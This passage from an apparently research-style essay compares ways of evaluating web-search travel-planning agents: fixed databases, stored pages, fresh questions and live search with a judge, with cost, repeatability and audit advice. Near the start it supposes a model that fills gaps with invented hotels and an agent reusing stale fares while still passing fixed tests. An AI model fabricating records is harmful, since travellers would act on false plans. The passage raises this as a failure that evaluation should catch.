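In *InfoDeepSeek*, Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that fixed collections leave out much of what agents face in use, including dead links, changing pages and unstable search results. Suppose a booking site starts blocking a travel-planning agent's search tool, and the model that writes the records begins to fill the gaps with invented hotels. The agent would still pass a test on a fixed collection, because the test uses pages stored before the block. An agent that reuses yesterday's fares will also do well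 on such a test if the fares in the collection never change.

A fixed collection can include pages that were already out of date when they were saved. *VeriTrip* tested the effect of misleading pages about attractions. GPT-4o-mini's delivery rate fell from 57.7 to 49.1 percent when the collection included them, and its factual reliability fell from 48.9 to 47.3 percent. But the researchers chose how many such pages to include, so only live use can show how often an agent encounters them, or which accurate pages have become outdated since they were saved.

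Some evidence suggests that stored collections are close enough to live search for other kinds of research. *DR³-Eval* (2026) compared its stored documents with live search for two models and found no obvious systematic bias. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran one small model with both kinds of search. The model scored moderately lower with live search on tests that depend on retrieval, but it did well on the same tests with both. A result from one model doesn't show that two models would rank in the same order under both kinds of search, and neither study involves room prices.

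The evidence from travel planning is less reassuring. ATLAS led ReAct by 24 points in the sandbox but by only 5 on first plans with live search, though the live test also had fewer constraints.

Testing on the live web doesn't automatically cover changing facts either. Xi and colleagues let agents search the live web, but they too accept only questions whose answers stay the same.

| Method | Repeatability | Cost | Realism | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
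|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a closed database | The same plan always gets the same score | High to build, almost nothing to score | Low, because the records are complete and consistent | Invented items, impossible schedules, overspending | Misread or outdated web pages |
| Stored pages and a hidden fact base | High, as long as the matching software stays the same | High to build and renew, low to score | Medium, with real pages from one period | Misread pages, wrong details from memory, false citations | Newly blocked sites, later changes, errors that the fact base shares |
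| Fresh questions with known answers | Medium, because the answers stay fixed but search results vary | About $700 per release for news, plus searches | Medium, with live search but single questions | Failed searches, reliance on memory | Errors in composing a plan, changing prices |
| Live search and a judge | Low, even with saved pages | Rises with every item, plus human checks | High | Blocked sites, outdated pages, changed prices | Falsehoods that many sites repeat, and anything else the judge wrongly accepts |

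Fixed rules make scoring cheap, but running the agent still costs money. In *TREK*, GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task, or 37 million for all 800 tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used nearly six times as many.

### Which method to use

A developer who tests every new version of an agent needs to know whether the latest change broke something. A stored collection of pages is better for this than live search, because the web may change between tests. The developer can build the collection from the agent's own live runs. *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends saving the raw search responses so that others can replay them. But the next version of the agent may send a query that nobody has saved, so the developer needs a small search engine that can run any query over the saved pages.

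Building a full fact base takes time, so a team can start by checking each plan against the agent's log, then add verified facts for the places that come up most often. Each version of the agent should run several times on the same requests, since a model's output varies even when the pages stay the same. Keeping some requests hidden during development also prevents anyone from tuning the agent to them.

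The developer should run a live audit of perhaps 50 plans once a month. If 45 are clean, the 95 percent interval for the share of clean plans runs from 79 to 96 percent, so an audit of this size can reveal a serious new problem but can't rank two similar versions. The audit is mainly useful for finding errors that don't appear in tests on the stored collection. The developer can add the pages behind each of these errors to the collection, so that every later version is tested on them.

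The right method for comparing systems depends on the claim being tested. A closed database and fixed rules are enough to test a claim about planning, and researchers can also use them to check whether a traveller could carry out the plans. Testing a claim about how well models read web pages requires a stored collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) points out that a fixed collection lets researchers separate the search tool's contribution from the model's, because they can change one and keep the other the same.

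*LiveNewsBench* shows how much a model's score can depend on its search setup. With the same search tools and limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82 percent of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 74 percent. With each company's own search service, Claude fell to 40 percent and GPT-5.2 rose to 90. Zhang and colleagues couldn't control how much those services searched, so the second comparison is between products rather than models.

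Only a live test can support a claim that one product makes fewer false statements than another on the real web. Adding a set of fresh questions takes little extra work and shows whether a system finds facts by searching or already has them from training. Researchers with the resources for two methods should pair a stored collection with a smaller live test and publish both scores. A change in the systems' ranking between the two is also a useful result.

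An operator of a deployed planner needs live checks because users get plans built from the current web. Fixed rules should still come first, since they take little enough compute to run on every plan. A script can run the log check and reject any journey that leaves too little time. The judge can then check a random sample of plans from real requests each week. Failed bookings and complaints also help, though they come only from people who tried to follow their plans.

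The operator should also run the deployed agent on a stored collection every month. Comparing that score with the score from live search helps locate the cause of a change.

| | Live score holds steady | Live score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stored score holds steady | No sign of a problem | The web, the search service, the users' requests or the judge may have changed |
| Stored score falls | The agent may be worse in a way that the live sample is too small to show | The agent has probably changed, perhaps because its host updated the model |

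If only the live score falls, the judge is the easiest possible cause to rule out. The operator can rerun it on saved pages from an earlier month, for which people have already determined the correct answers. If the judge is as accurate as before, the operator can next check whether a major booking site has started blocking the agent.
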